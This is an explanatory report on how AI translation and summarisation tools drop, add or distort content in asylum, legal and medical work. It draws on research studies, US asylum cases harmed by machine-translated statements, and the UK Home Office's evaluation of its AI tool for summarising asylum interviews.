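# Serious harm from AI translation and summarisation in asylum, legal and medical settings

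## How translations and summaries go wrong, and why they are called low-risk

Machine translation turns a text in one language into a text in another, and automatic summarisation turns a long text into a shorter one. Immigration officers, police, social workers and hospital staff now use both. An AI scribe also records a consultation or interview and writes a transcript, note or summary of it. Whoever handles the case next often reads the output of these tools instead of the original. The most important quality of the output is therefore faithfulness, which means that it gives the content of its source with nothing important added, dropped or changed.

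### How a model writes, and why good prose proves little

A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the source text and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats until the text is finished. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write the average score that a model gives to a summary *S* of *T* words, given a source *X*, as

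$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is word number *t* and $s_{<t}$ is all the words before it. Each word's score depends on both the source and the sentence so far, so a word can score well because the source supports it or because it usually comes next in sentences of that kind. The sum does not separate the two. Karkehabadi and colleagues also tested whether scores from four models could be used to pick out incomplete summaries. They built 80 pairs of summaries, alike except that one of each pair lacked a particular fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the results were 0.58 to 0.60.

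A system trained on an enormous quantity of English will write correct English whatever the source language, even if it misinterprets the source. Its interpretation tends to be least accurate for low-resource languages such as Pashto and Dari, which have little text available for training.

Translation researchers have long distinguished fluency, which is whether the output reads naturally, from adequacy, an older term for faithfulness. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can judge fluency from the output alone but must compare the output with the source to judge adequacy. A natural-sounding sentence may leave content out, reverse who did what to whom, or settle a question that the source left open. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be either man's. A translation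 that assigns it to Mohan reads better than the original but adds information that the source didn't contain.

COMET, a standard automatic score, rates a translation using both the source and a human translator's version, but it depends more on the human version. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced the source sentences with unrelated ones. For German into English, the average score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the human version instead, it fell to 0.43. A high COMET score therefore mostly reflects similarity to one translator's wording. People may have a similar bias. In a small pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to clumsy output than to misleading output.

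### The kinds of error

An omission is a faithfulness error in which the output leaves out something important in the source. An addition, which most people call a hallucination, is content in the output that is not in the source. A changed meaning is an error in which the output includes the right element but alters it, for example by dropping a negation or changing a pronoun, a number or a drug name. A changed scope makes a qualified statement general. The examples below are invented.

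| Error | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I left in March, after soldiers came to the house for my brother." | "The applicant left in March." |
| Addition | "She has had headaches since Monday." | "She has had headaches and blurred vision since Monday." |
| Changed meaning (negation) | "I had not seen the man before that night." | "I had seen the man before that night." |
| Changed meaning (pronoun) | "My aunt hit my father because he was drunk." | "My aunt hit my father because she was drunk." |
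| Changed meaning (number) | "Fifteen men came to the shop." | "Fifty men came to the shop." |
| Changed meaning (drug name) | "Take hydroxyzine at night" (for itching) | "Take hydralazine at night" (for high blood pressure) |
| Changed scope | "In daylight we could use the road safely." | "The family could use the road safely." |

These categories overlap. Dropping "in daylight" omits two words and also broadens the claim. Researchers also classify errors differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives an AI judge of financial summaries a list of ten kinds of hallucination, which includes dropped qualifiers but not missing facts. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, has categories that matter a good deal for interviews, such as attributing one speaker's words to another.

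Additions get most of the attention, and they are common. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three commercial models and found that unsupported claims were the main failure. But omissions may be just as common where people look for them. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector for facts missing from AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its findings for 25 admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. That count is somewhat generous because it includes any omission that either clinician accepted, but it also excludes any that the detector missed.

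### Summaries broader than their source

Changed scope is the easiest of these errors to underestimate because each shift is so small. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured it in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, published in Royal Society Open Science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full-length clinical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

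Coders looked for three changes in how a text stated its results. The first was from a finding about a specific group to a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category ("the drug prevents strokes"). The second was from past tense to present, and the third was from a description to a recommendation. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of them with high agreement.

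Across all the abstracts, the odds of containing at least one such broad conclusion were about twice as high for the models' summaries as for the originals, but the results varied widely. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. With a plain request for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Across all the prompts, the share of summaries with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher for these three models than for the originals.

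In one of the paper's examples, the original text concluded that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses and the time limit, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

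Human summarisers exaggerate as well, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with specialists who had summarised the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the specialists' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists were experts writing for other experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

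Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. DeepSeek's share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Peters and Chin-Yee only guess at the reason. Removing the randomness from how a model picks its next word cut the odds by 76%. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception to the general pattern. None of the three versions differed significantly from the abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved under the accuracy instruction.

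These figures measure changes in wording, not the rate of dangerous mistakes. A summary that turns "was associated" into "is associated" counts the same as one with an unsupported remark about safety, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but overgeneralisation persists, at least in AI research agents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that take a result from one experimental set-up and leave out the limits on where it applies. Writers also cannot rely on readers to supply the missing limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements differently.

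### Who can see the error

Added text is at least visible to the reader. If a summary adds blurred vision to a patient's symptoms, a doctor who remembers the patient may question it, but a colleague covering the ward has no reason to.

An omission is hard to notice because the text that remains can seem complete. "The applicant left in March" is true and grammatical, and only someone who opens the interview record will find that it leaves out the soldiers. Software also has trouble detecting omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed word lists to which the experimenters had added wrong entries or from which they had deleted right ones. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. A larger one recovered 38% of the deletions, but it also proposed more than five needless additions for every list that had nothing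 wrong with it. Word lists are very different from case files, but *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found the same imbalance in actual summaries. Some evidence points the other way. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 did well at spotting missed turns when it had the whole conversation to compare. The method that Karkehabadi and colleagues propose also separates complete from incomplete summaries fairly well (0.76 to 0.83 on the scale above), but only for a fact that somebody has already picked out as worth checking.

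Someone who reads only one of the two languages cannot spot a mistranslation. If an asylum applicant reads only Dari and the officer only English, neither can check the translation against the original. A nurse and a patient who do not share a language have the same problem with a discharge sheet. A changed number or a lost negation can go unnoticed until someone who reads both languages compares the texts.

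Human review means that a person checks or approves an AI output before anyone uses it. A reviewer who understands the source language and consults the source can in principle catch every error in the table, while one who reads only the output can catch clumsy prose and some additions. Experiments on readers can measure how much reviewers catch in practice. Policies often promise "human review" without specifying whether the reviewer must consult the source.

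### The case for the low-risk label

Laws and government policies on AI commonly sort systems into risk tiers, which determine what duties apply, from almost none to heavy ones. Some rules assign tiers mainly by the task the system performs, while others use the setting, meaning the institution and decision in which people use the output. For example, translating a canteen menu and translating an account of torture are the same task in different settings. A rule based on task will tend to put both in a low tier, and there are reasonable grounds for doing so.

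One argument for calling translation and summarisation tools low-risk is that they don't make decisions. On this view, a translation conveys an asylum claimant's words to the officer, and the officer decides. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses this idea. Under *Recital 53* in its preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance. One example is a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals with how far the resulting exemption reaches.

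A person also stays responsible for the output. Under the Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, staff remain accountable for whatever they create, share or use, and may not let generative AI make final decisions. A caseworker or doctor who signs a record is responsible for it, and appeals, complaints procedures and second opinions existed to correct human mistakes long before AI.

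Translation and summarisation are also called low-risk because they are so ordinary. According to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025), Irish public-service guidelines list language translation and the analysis of lengthy documents among the tasks AI may support. Nearly all such work is harmless. A rule that attached heavy duties to every translation would mostly affect newsletters and meeting notes, and might drive staff to use the same tools privately on their phones.

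The strongest argument for calling these tools low-risk is that the alternative may be worse. The US Department of Labor marks a planned translation tool as not "high impact" and lists its benefit as better access to services for people who do not speak English. A patient sent home with machine-translated instructions might otherwise get English ones that she cannot read. Interpreters are scarce in some languages, they also make mistakes, and waiting for one has its own risks. A tool that makes a serious error in one document out of fifty could still be better than no translation, depending on what the error is and whether anyone can catch it.

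The first two arguments hold only if the output is faithful, or if someone notices when it is not. A summary that leaves out the soldiers changes the substance of the decision, even though the software decided nothing. The US Department of Homeland Security had classed some of its AI systems as not affecting rights on the ground that a human reviews the output. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy publication, objects that the output may still go into an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results. The department has continued to use such exemptions. In January 2026 FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the department made heavy use in its inventory of a procedure for declaring a system "not high-impact" where the rules presume that it is high-impact.

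The UK government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* contrasts deepfakes, which people watch for, with the more ordinary risk of an employee using AI to write a report and having no time to check it. The ordinary risk is far more likely to go unnoticed until it becomes a crisis.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate

In each of the following cases, an asylum claim, a criminal case, a child's safety or a patient's care depended on a translation or summary, and someone caught an error in it and left a record. Because errors that nobody caught or recorded are missing, these cases cannot be used to estimate how often such harm happens.

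Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the filters an incident must pass through to reach a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, and the report must be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. Any of these filters can exclude a bad translation in an asylum claim. An applicant whose refusal cites contradictions in her account may never learn that the software introduced them. If she does, she may have no lawyer and good reason to avoid publicity. Mengesha and colleagues rate subtle harm to marginalised people that leaves little institutional record as the least likely kind to be included.

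In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news stories. They concluded that it is neither a complete nor a representative set of AI harms. Its reports are almost all in English, and journalists favour surprising and controversial stories. Such data, they note, usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

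Calculating an error rate would also require knowing the total number of translations. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report problems, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. Ten known errors could come from a thousand translations or ten million. Some errors go undetected, so the true number of failures is higher than the known number. But collections of incidents also leave out the discharge sheets that a machine translated correctly, so reading only the failures can make the tools look worse than they are.

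## Machine-translated asylum claims in the United States

People who ask for asylum in the United States have to tell their story in English on an application form, then again aloud to an asylum officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an immigration judge, or both. If they don't speak English, each version reaches the official as a translation. If the versions differ, the official may decide that the applicant is lying, even if the translation caused the difference.

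### The Pashto statement

The best-known example comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her first interviews that she had gone through a certain event alone, but her written statement, in English, seemed to include other people. The judge refused her asylum because of the discrepancy.

In 2020 the woman was working with Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

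The English statement contained no sign of the mistake. "We" is unremarkable in an account of danger because people often face danger with relatives. As far as the published accounts show, nobody compared the statement with the Pashto until after the refusal.

Rest of World does not name the tool used in the case or report who used it. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* blames the government's reliance on unsupervised machine translation. But applicants normally file their own statements, so the woman herself, a volunteer or a lawyer may have used an app to translate hers. This matters because a rule for officials would not stop applicants from using such apps.

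The details also vary between accounts. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described what sounds like the same case, but said the language was Dari and the example was recent. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a short summary of reporting by The Guardian, gives a different reason why "we" led to refusals. It says officials thought several people had filed one application. There may have been two cases, or one that changed as people retold it.

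The outcome is unclear too. Respond Crisis Translation includes the Afghan woman's refusal in a list of cases that it says were eventually "won". It also mentions an asylum seeker, possibly the same woman, who succeeded after an earlier refusal caused by machine translation. None of these accounts quotes the judge's decision, so the only evidence that the pronoun led to the refusal is the translators' word. They could read both languages, which makes their account much more credible, but they also campaign against the use of machine translation in asylum cases.

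### Why a small discrepancy can sink a claim

Few asylum seekers can prove what happened to them with documents, so their claims depend heavily on whether the official believes them. According to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, an online law library, an immigration judge may consider factors including the applicant's demeanour, how plausible the account is, whether the written and oral statements agree, and whether each is consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

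The inconsistency does not have to concern anything important. Courts used to disregard discrepancies that did not go to the heart of a claim, but Congress ended that rule for applications filed on or after May 11, 2005. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, pointed this out to an applicant who had tried to rely on the old rule.

Comparing accounts is a reasonable way to test a story that nobody can verify. Someone who has invented an attack may well forget which details she gave the first time. But the test treats every discrepancy as the applicant's own, and translation produces discrepancies even when the applicant has been perfectly consistent. Suppose that an official can compare *n* details across two accounts, and that translation alters each detail in each account with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one detail comes out wrong is

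$$1-(1-p)^{2n}$$

With 40 details and an error rate of 1%, the chance of a contradiction is about 55%. These numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent or equally noticeable. Still, a translation that gets 99 details in 100 right could make an honest applicant appear to contradict herself more often than not.

Recent appeals show the kind of discrepancy that judges have held against applicants. These cases concern interpreting at hearings, but the same reasoning would apply to machine translation.

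Joao Mbueno-Vita, a member of an Angolan opposition party, said that a police officer had hit him with a rifle as he tried to get off a bus after a rally in 2019. The immigration judge disbelieved him partly because he had said at different times that the injury was to his leg, ankle, knee and foot. When asked what the weapon was, he described it so confusingly that the government's lawyer asked whether he meant a bow and arrow. He replied that he did not know what that was. The judge treated answers like these as evasive. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the finding in *Mbueno-Vita v. Blanche* (Paez, 2026). Judge Paez held that the differences were trivial and that Mbueno-Vita had plainly not understood the questions. By then more than three years had passed since Mbueno-Vita applied.

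A month earlier, the Ninth Circuit considered a one-word discrepancy in *Perez-Ramos v. Blanche* (2026). Teresa Perez-Ramos, from Guatemala, had written that attackers poured boiling water on her son's leg, but at the hearing she said "foot". She speaks only Mam, a Mayan language, so one interpreter worked between English and Spanish and another between Spanish and Mam. Photographs and a clinic's report showed a burn on the lower leg. The court thought a mistranslation might explain the discrepancy, and it ordered the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, to treat her as credible.

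Discrepancies can be even smaller. The Eleventh Circuit reversed a finding against a man who had fled Cuba and whose accounts differed on two points: whether he passed a kidney stone on the day the police beat him or several days later, and whether he had travelled through ten countries or "about 11 or 12".

These applicants won only on appeal, and appeals courts defer heavily to the original finding. In a case on FindLaw, one judge wrote that the immigration authorities had seriously erred in holding the English translation of a bail receipt against a Christian applicant from China, but still agreed that she should lose. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit accepted that an applicant named Vuvu had some difficulties with interpretation. It rejected his complaint because the immigration judge had repeated and clarified questions, and Vuvu had not explained how better interpreting would have removed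 the inconsistencies.

To explain that, an applicant needs someone to go back to the original words. Officials can also do this, and it need not take long. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ayvazyan v. Gonzales*, an immigration judge had based a decision on the word "hospitalized" in the translation of an Armenian certificate. The appeals court pointed out that the judge could have asked the interpreter at the hearing to clarify the word, or asked the applicant to read the original aloud.

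Written machine translation makes such errors harder to challenge in one respect. Mbueno-Vita repeatedly said that he did not understand, and the appeals court relied on the transcript that recorded this. A translated statement in fluent English contains no record of confusion, so an appeals court has nothing to suggest that "we" was originally "I".

Translation tools get some of the details wrong that officials are likely to compare. Muhammed Yaseen, another translator at Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World that the tools he had tested could not translate certain Dari words for relatives, or specialised terms such as military ranks. Rank can be vital to the claim of a former soldier who fought alongside US forces. If his form gives one rank and he gives another at the interview, officials may think he never served.

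### Other cases reported in 2023

Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported more errors of this kind in 2023, including names translated as months of the year and incorrect time frames. Its most detailed case is a 49-year-old Brazilian who asked to be called Carlos. He had fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read or write, and he said that for months he could not communicate with officials or even other detainees.

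Carlos filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet's voice recorder, and an app translated his words. He could not read English or Portuguese, so he could not check the result. Samara Zuza, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation who later worked with him, found the wrong city, the wrong state and reversed sentences on the form that went to the court. Zuza thinks these errors caused the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention, but Context cites no ruling that confirms this. Carlos left detention in May 2020, after he and Zuza had begun working together, and was applying for US residency when Context spoke to him.

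*Machine Translation at the Border* wrongly gives the mistranslation as the cause of Carlos's detention. According to Context, he was already in detention when he used the app.

Translation tools can also harm applicants when their own lawyers use them. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation and used to work for Google Translate, told Context about a woman whose attorneys missed a crucial detail in her account of domestic abuse. The translation app they relied on kept breaking down, and they ran out of time. The app may not have mistranslated anything. Context does not report what the detail was or how the case ended.

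The Guardian reported another of Koren's cases that year, and Futurism summarised the report. A woman fleeing her abusive father called him "mi jefe", informal Spanish for "my father". The translation app translated this literally as "my boss", and the authorities refused her application. The mistake changed her claim from one about family violence to one about workplace violence. Spanish has an enormous amount of training text, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the error. Respond Crisis Translation says the application was initially refused and counts the case among those later won.

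All of these cases reached reporters through one organisation, which supplies human translators and asks for donations to pay for its work. This is a reason to treat the only figure from the reporting with care, though it does not make the cases untrue. Koren told Context that a translator in the group had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This is one person's second-hand estimate, with no published count and no definition of a problem. People also tend to go to crisis translators after something has gone wrong, so his cases may not be typical.

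The number may have begun as a prediction rather than an estimate of past cases. Yaseen told Rest of World that if officials relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions for refugees to be incorrect. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* also gives the figure as a prediction. If Koren had the same remark in mind, she presented a prediction as a record of past cases.

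### Google Translate in refugee vetting

In the cases above, a faulty translation usually entered the file with the applicant's own papers. Officials have also used machine translation to investigate applicants, who may never see the result. In 2019 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described an internal USCIS manual for officers who checked refugees' social media. The agency told them that "the most efficient approach" to translating posts was to use a free online service from Google, Yahoo, Bing or another search engine. The manual included step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained it through a public records request.

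ProPublica asked language professors to try the method on casual tweets. An Urdu speaker had joked about getting plenty of spankings, and plenty of love, from his parents. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer who read that would at least know that something was wrong. A satirical tweet in Persian mocked Iranian officials with relatives in the West by asking whose child lived in America. Google's translation was "When will you taste America?", which is fluent English and might worry someone looking for threats.

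The agency acknowledged in the manual that online services might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial writing, and as a safeguard it let officers decide whether to request an expert translation. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that an officer who does not know the language is unlikely to know when a post needs one. USCIS staff had already concluded, in a draft review of a pilot programme, that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for social media. Another review, from 2016, found that two cases had required native Arabic and knowledge of the region.

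The manual is only known to have applied to refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. In 2017, 1,679 such people entered, about 3% of refugee admissions. USCIS had stated that it would not refuse refugee resettlement on social media information alone. The agency did not answer when ProPublica asked whether officers used the same procedure for other refugees, or whether it was still in force.

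### Providers' warnings and terms of use

Google advised users at the time that its translation service was not "intended to replace human translators". Four years later, when Context asked about asylum cases, a spokesperson said that Google rigorously tested its systems so that each of its 133 languages met a high standard, and that the service was free. Dari was not one of them, and Leila Lorenzo, the policy director of Respond Crisis Translation, said on PBS News Hour that Google Translate treated it as part of Persian, although the Persian of Afghanistan differs from that of Iran.

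In March 2023, OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for "high-risk government decision-making", including work on migration and asylum. That wording probably would not have stopped any of the errors described here. An officer who pastes in a statement to find out what it means could reasonably think that the software is translating and that the decision is still the officer's, which is the same argument for placing translation tools in a low risk tier. The prohibition also did not cover Carlos or the attorneys whose app broke down, because they were not making government decisions.

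Translation companies generally insist on human review. Sara Haj-Hassan, then chief operations officer of Tarjimly, which connects refugees with volunteer translators, told Rest of World that it would be irresponsible to trust machine translations completely without human review. Tarjimly's volunteers can check a machine translation against the original text, which an asylum officer who reads only English cannot do.

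Multilingual Connections, a translation company near Chicago, was just as cautious, though it had a commercial reason to like the technology. It told Context that it was using more machine translation, always with a person involved. It had tried the tools on extracts from law enforcement interviews, and production director Katie Baumann said that "a lot of it is nonsense" and would not save any time. Translation software has improved a great deal since then.

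### What the agencies use now

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a translation tool for immigration interviews. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security lists it as "Real-Time Language Translation Services", built with Microsoft Azure. The department classes the tool as "high-impact", a federal label for AI whose output can be a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

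The department listed the tool as not yet deployed in the inventory it published in January 2026, but gave a start date of June 2025 in the July update. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Bowman also objected that ICE had been using the tool in interviews for a year before the public inventory showed it.

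The Intercept (2025) reported that ICE has also replaced its recruits' Spanish training with translation technology. A department spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, said that this saved money and let officers communicate with people from more countries, but she did not answer a follow-up question about which technology ICE uses. The case for the technology is strongest for languages that ICE would never have taught. Dropping Spanish training has a downside, because an officer who knows some Spanish can notice when an app mistranslates a reference to someone's father as "boss".

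USCIS uses an AI service that translates foreign-language documents into English almost instantly, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026). Its refugee and asylum directorate also has a tool that searches the written accounts in applications for similar wording, which might indicate fraud. Alma, a company that handles immigration filings for employers, notes that officers still make every final decision, by the department's account. The combination is a little worrying because if many applicants use the same translation software, it may give their separate accounts some of the same phrases.

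Human interpreters still do much of the spoken work. Slator's *US-Based SOS International Bags USD 875M DOJ Language Services Contract* reports a contract for the immigration courts that could last seven years and covers interpreting in person, by phone and by video. In Slator's *US Department of Homeland Security Seeks Remote Interpreters*, the department estimates that it needs 13 to 23 million minutes of interpreting a year, mainly for asylum and refugee work. ICE (2025) reports that it spent $4.5 million on professional language services in the 2024 fiscal year and that requests for written translation and audio transcription rose 57%.

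Asylum applicants have to arrange some of the translation themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) petitioned against a USCIS rule that requires people to bring their own interpreters to affirmative asylum interviews, which are for applicants not already facing deportation in court. In February 2025, according to the law firm Miller Mayer, the immigration courts withdrew guidance that had directed judges to make sure people got interpretation in their preferred language. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the guidance had also called for reasonable access to translation of applications and case documents outside court. Applicants who don't get this help and can't afford a translator may have little choice but to use a translation app.

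An immigration judge may not find out that an asylum claim was machine-translated. *AI Comes to Immigration Court*, by immigration researcher Austin Kocher, describes a 2025 memo in which Sirce Owen, the immigration courts' acting director, stated that the courts neither ban generative AI in their proceedings nor require anyone to disclose its use. Owen mostly warns about invented legal citations, which a judge can look up without knowing another language.

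Little public information is available about the results of using machine translation in asylum claims. Refugees International, an advocacy group, has sued USCIS for records of how it uses AI to process asylum claims, as Law360's *USCIS Pressed To Unveil How It Uses AI In Asylum Cases* reported.

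## The UK Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses AI at a later stage than in the American cases above. After an official interviews the claimant, a language model summarises the transcript, and the caseworker who decides the claim receives both. If the claimant spoke through an interpreter, the transcript includes any mistakes the interpreter made, but the caseworker can compare the summary with the transcript because both are in English. The main dispute is over how carefully caseworkers read the transcript when they have a summary meant to save them time.

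### What the tool does

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries help caseworkers get to know a case, or return to one, with less mental effort.

The Home Office describes the software publicly only as "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. It spent six months collecting ministers' answers to two members of Parliament and replies to freedom of information requests, so its figures, though not its conclusions, come mostly from the Home Office. The group's earlier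 paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), names Methods Analytics as the Home Office's partner in developing the tool.

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a parliamentary answer by Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). All asylum caseworkers now have it. They have had a companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, since July 2025. It answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Together, the tools cover what the claimant said and what the Home Office knows about the country, the main things a caseworker has to weigh.

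### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried out the summaries in two of its decision-making units, the offices where caseworkers interview applicants and decide claims. It chose these two because they were available. In the first phase, over eight weeks in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, in September and October, 45 used them and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. That is only about three cases per person in each phase, so participants may have left many of their cases out of the logs.

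Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than the comparison group, a saving of 32%. These figures imply average times of about 49 minutes with summaries and 72 without. Participants reported their own times, and the Home Office gives no margin of error.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Norris confirmed this procedure in an earlier answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

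Even after this screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the survey after the first phase, which only 26 caseworkers answered, it represents six people. The Home Office left out the second survey because it drew just six replies. In the first survey, 77% found that the tool helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

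Some of the 11 caseworkers interviewed complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, and said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider. References would make it much quicker to check a doubtful statement, but they would do less to help caseworkers find omissions, because something missing from the summary has no reference to follow.

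### The pilot tested screened summaries

The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Its staff had spot-checked decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. When they found fault with a decision, none of their reasons related to the tool.

This result applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. Specialists had removed every summary they recognised as inaccurate or incomplete, and these were the kinds most likely to mislead a caseworker. If bad summaries make wrong decisions more likely, the pilot could have detected this only through the ones the specialists missed. In ordinary use, nobody screens the summaries first, so caseworkers receive the 9% as well.

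The Home Office could have made the pilot's result more relevant by keeping the screening. But a specialist has to read the transcript to find out what a summary omits. Doing that for every claim could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the summary saves, and the Home Office did not publish how long the specialists spent on the screening.

Even without the screening, the pilot was too small to rule out a serious effect. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025, as the Electronic Immigration Network, an information service on immigration law, reported. Suppose that both groups in the pilot had this underlying error rate, and that assessors reviewed every logged case. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

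$$1.96\sqrt{0.42 \times 0.58\left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points either way. The real margin was wider because a spot check covers only some of the cases. If one summary in ten were bad, and a quarter of the bad ones spoiled a decision that would otherwise have been sound, the error rate would rise by 2.5 points. The pilot would almost certainly have missed that.

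The spot checks may also be unreliable. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) how senior caseworkers double-check the work of staff who assess decisions. In the year to October 2025, they found only 38% of the assessments they checked satisfactory. The share was even lower the year before, which included the pilot. These figures cover asylum units generally, so the two units in the pilot may have done better.

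The Home Office acknowledged some of these limits. It called the pilots small-scale and recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, then monitoring its accuracy continuously in the early stages. But according to Norris in Parallel Parliament, the arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out" when the tool went live.

### Checks after the rollout

From April to July 2026, specialists at the Home Office checked 203 summaries from ordinary use. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the results, based on the department's freedom of information replies. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Any summary that fails, or that a checker flags, goes to a second review. Reviewers looked at 56 summaries and failed 30, which is 15% of the original sample.

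| | Pilot, 2024 | Ordinary use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |
| Effect of rejection | Caseworker never saw the summary | Unclear |

A sample of this size gives only an approximate failure rate. If the Home Office chose the summaries at random, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the likely range:

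$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

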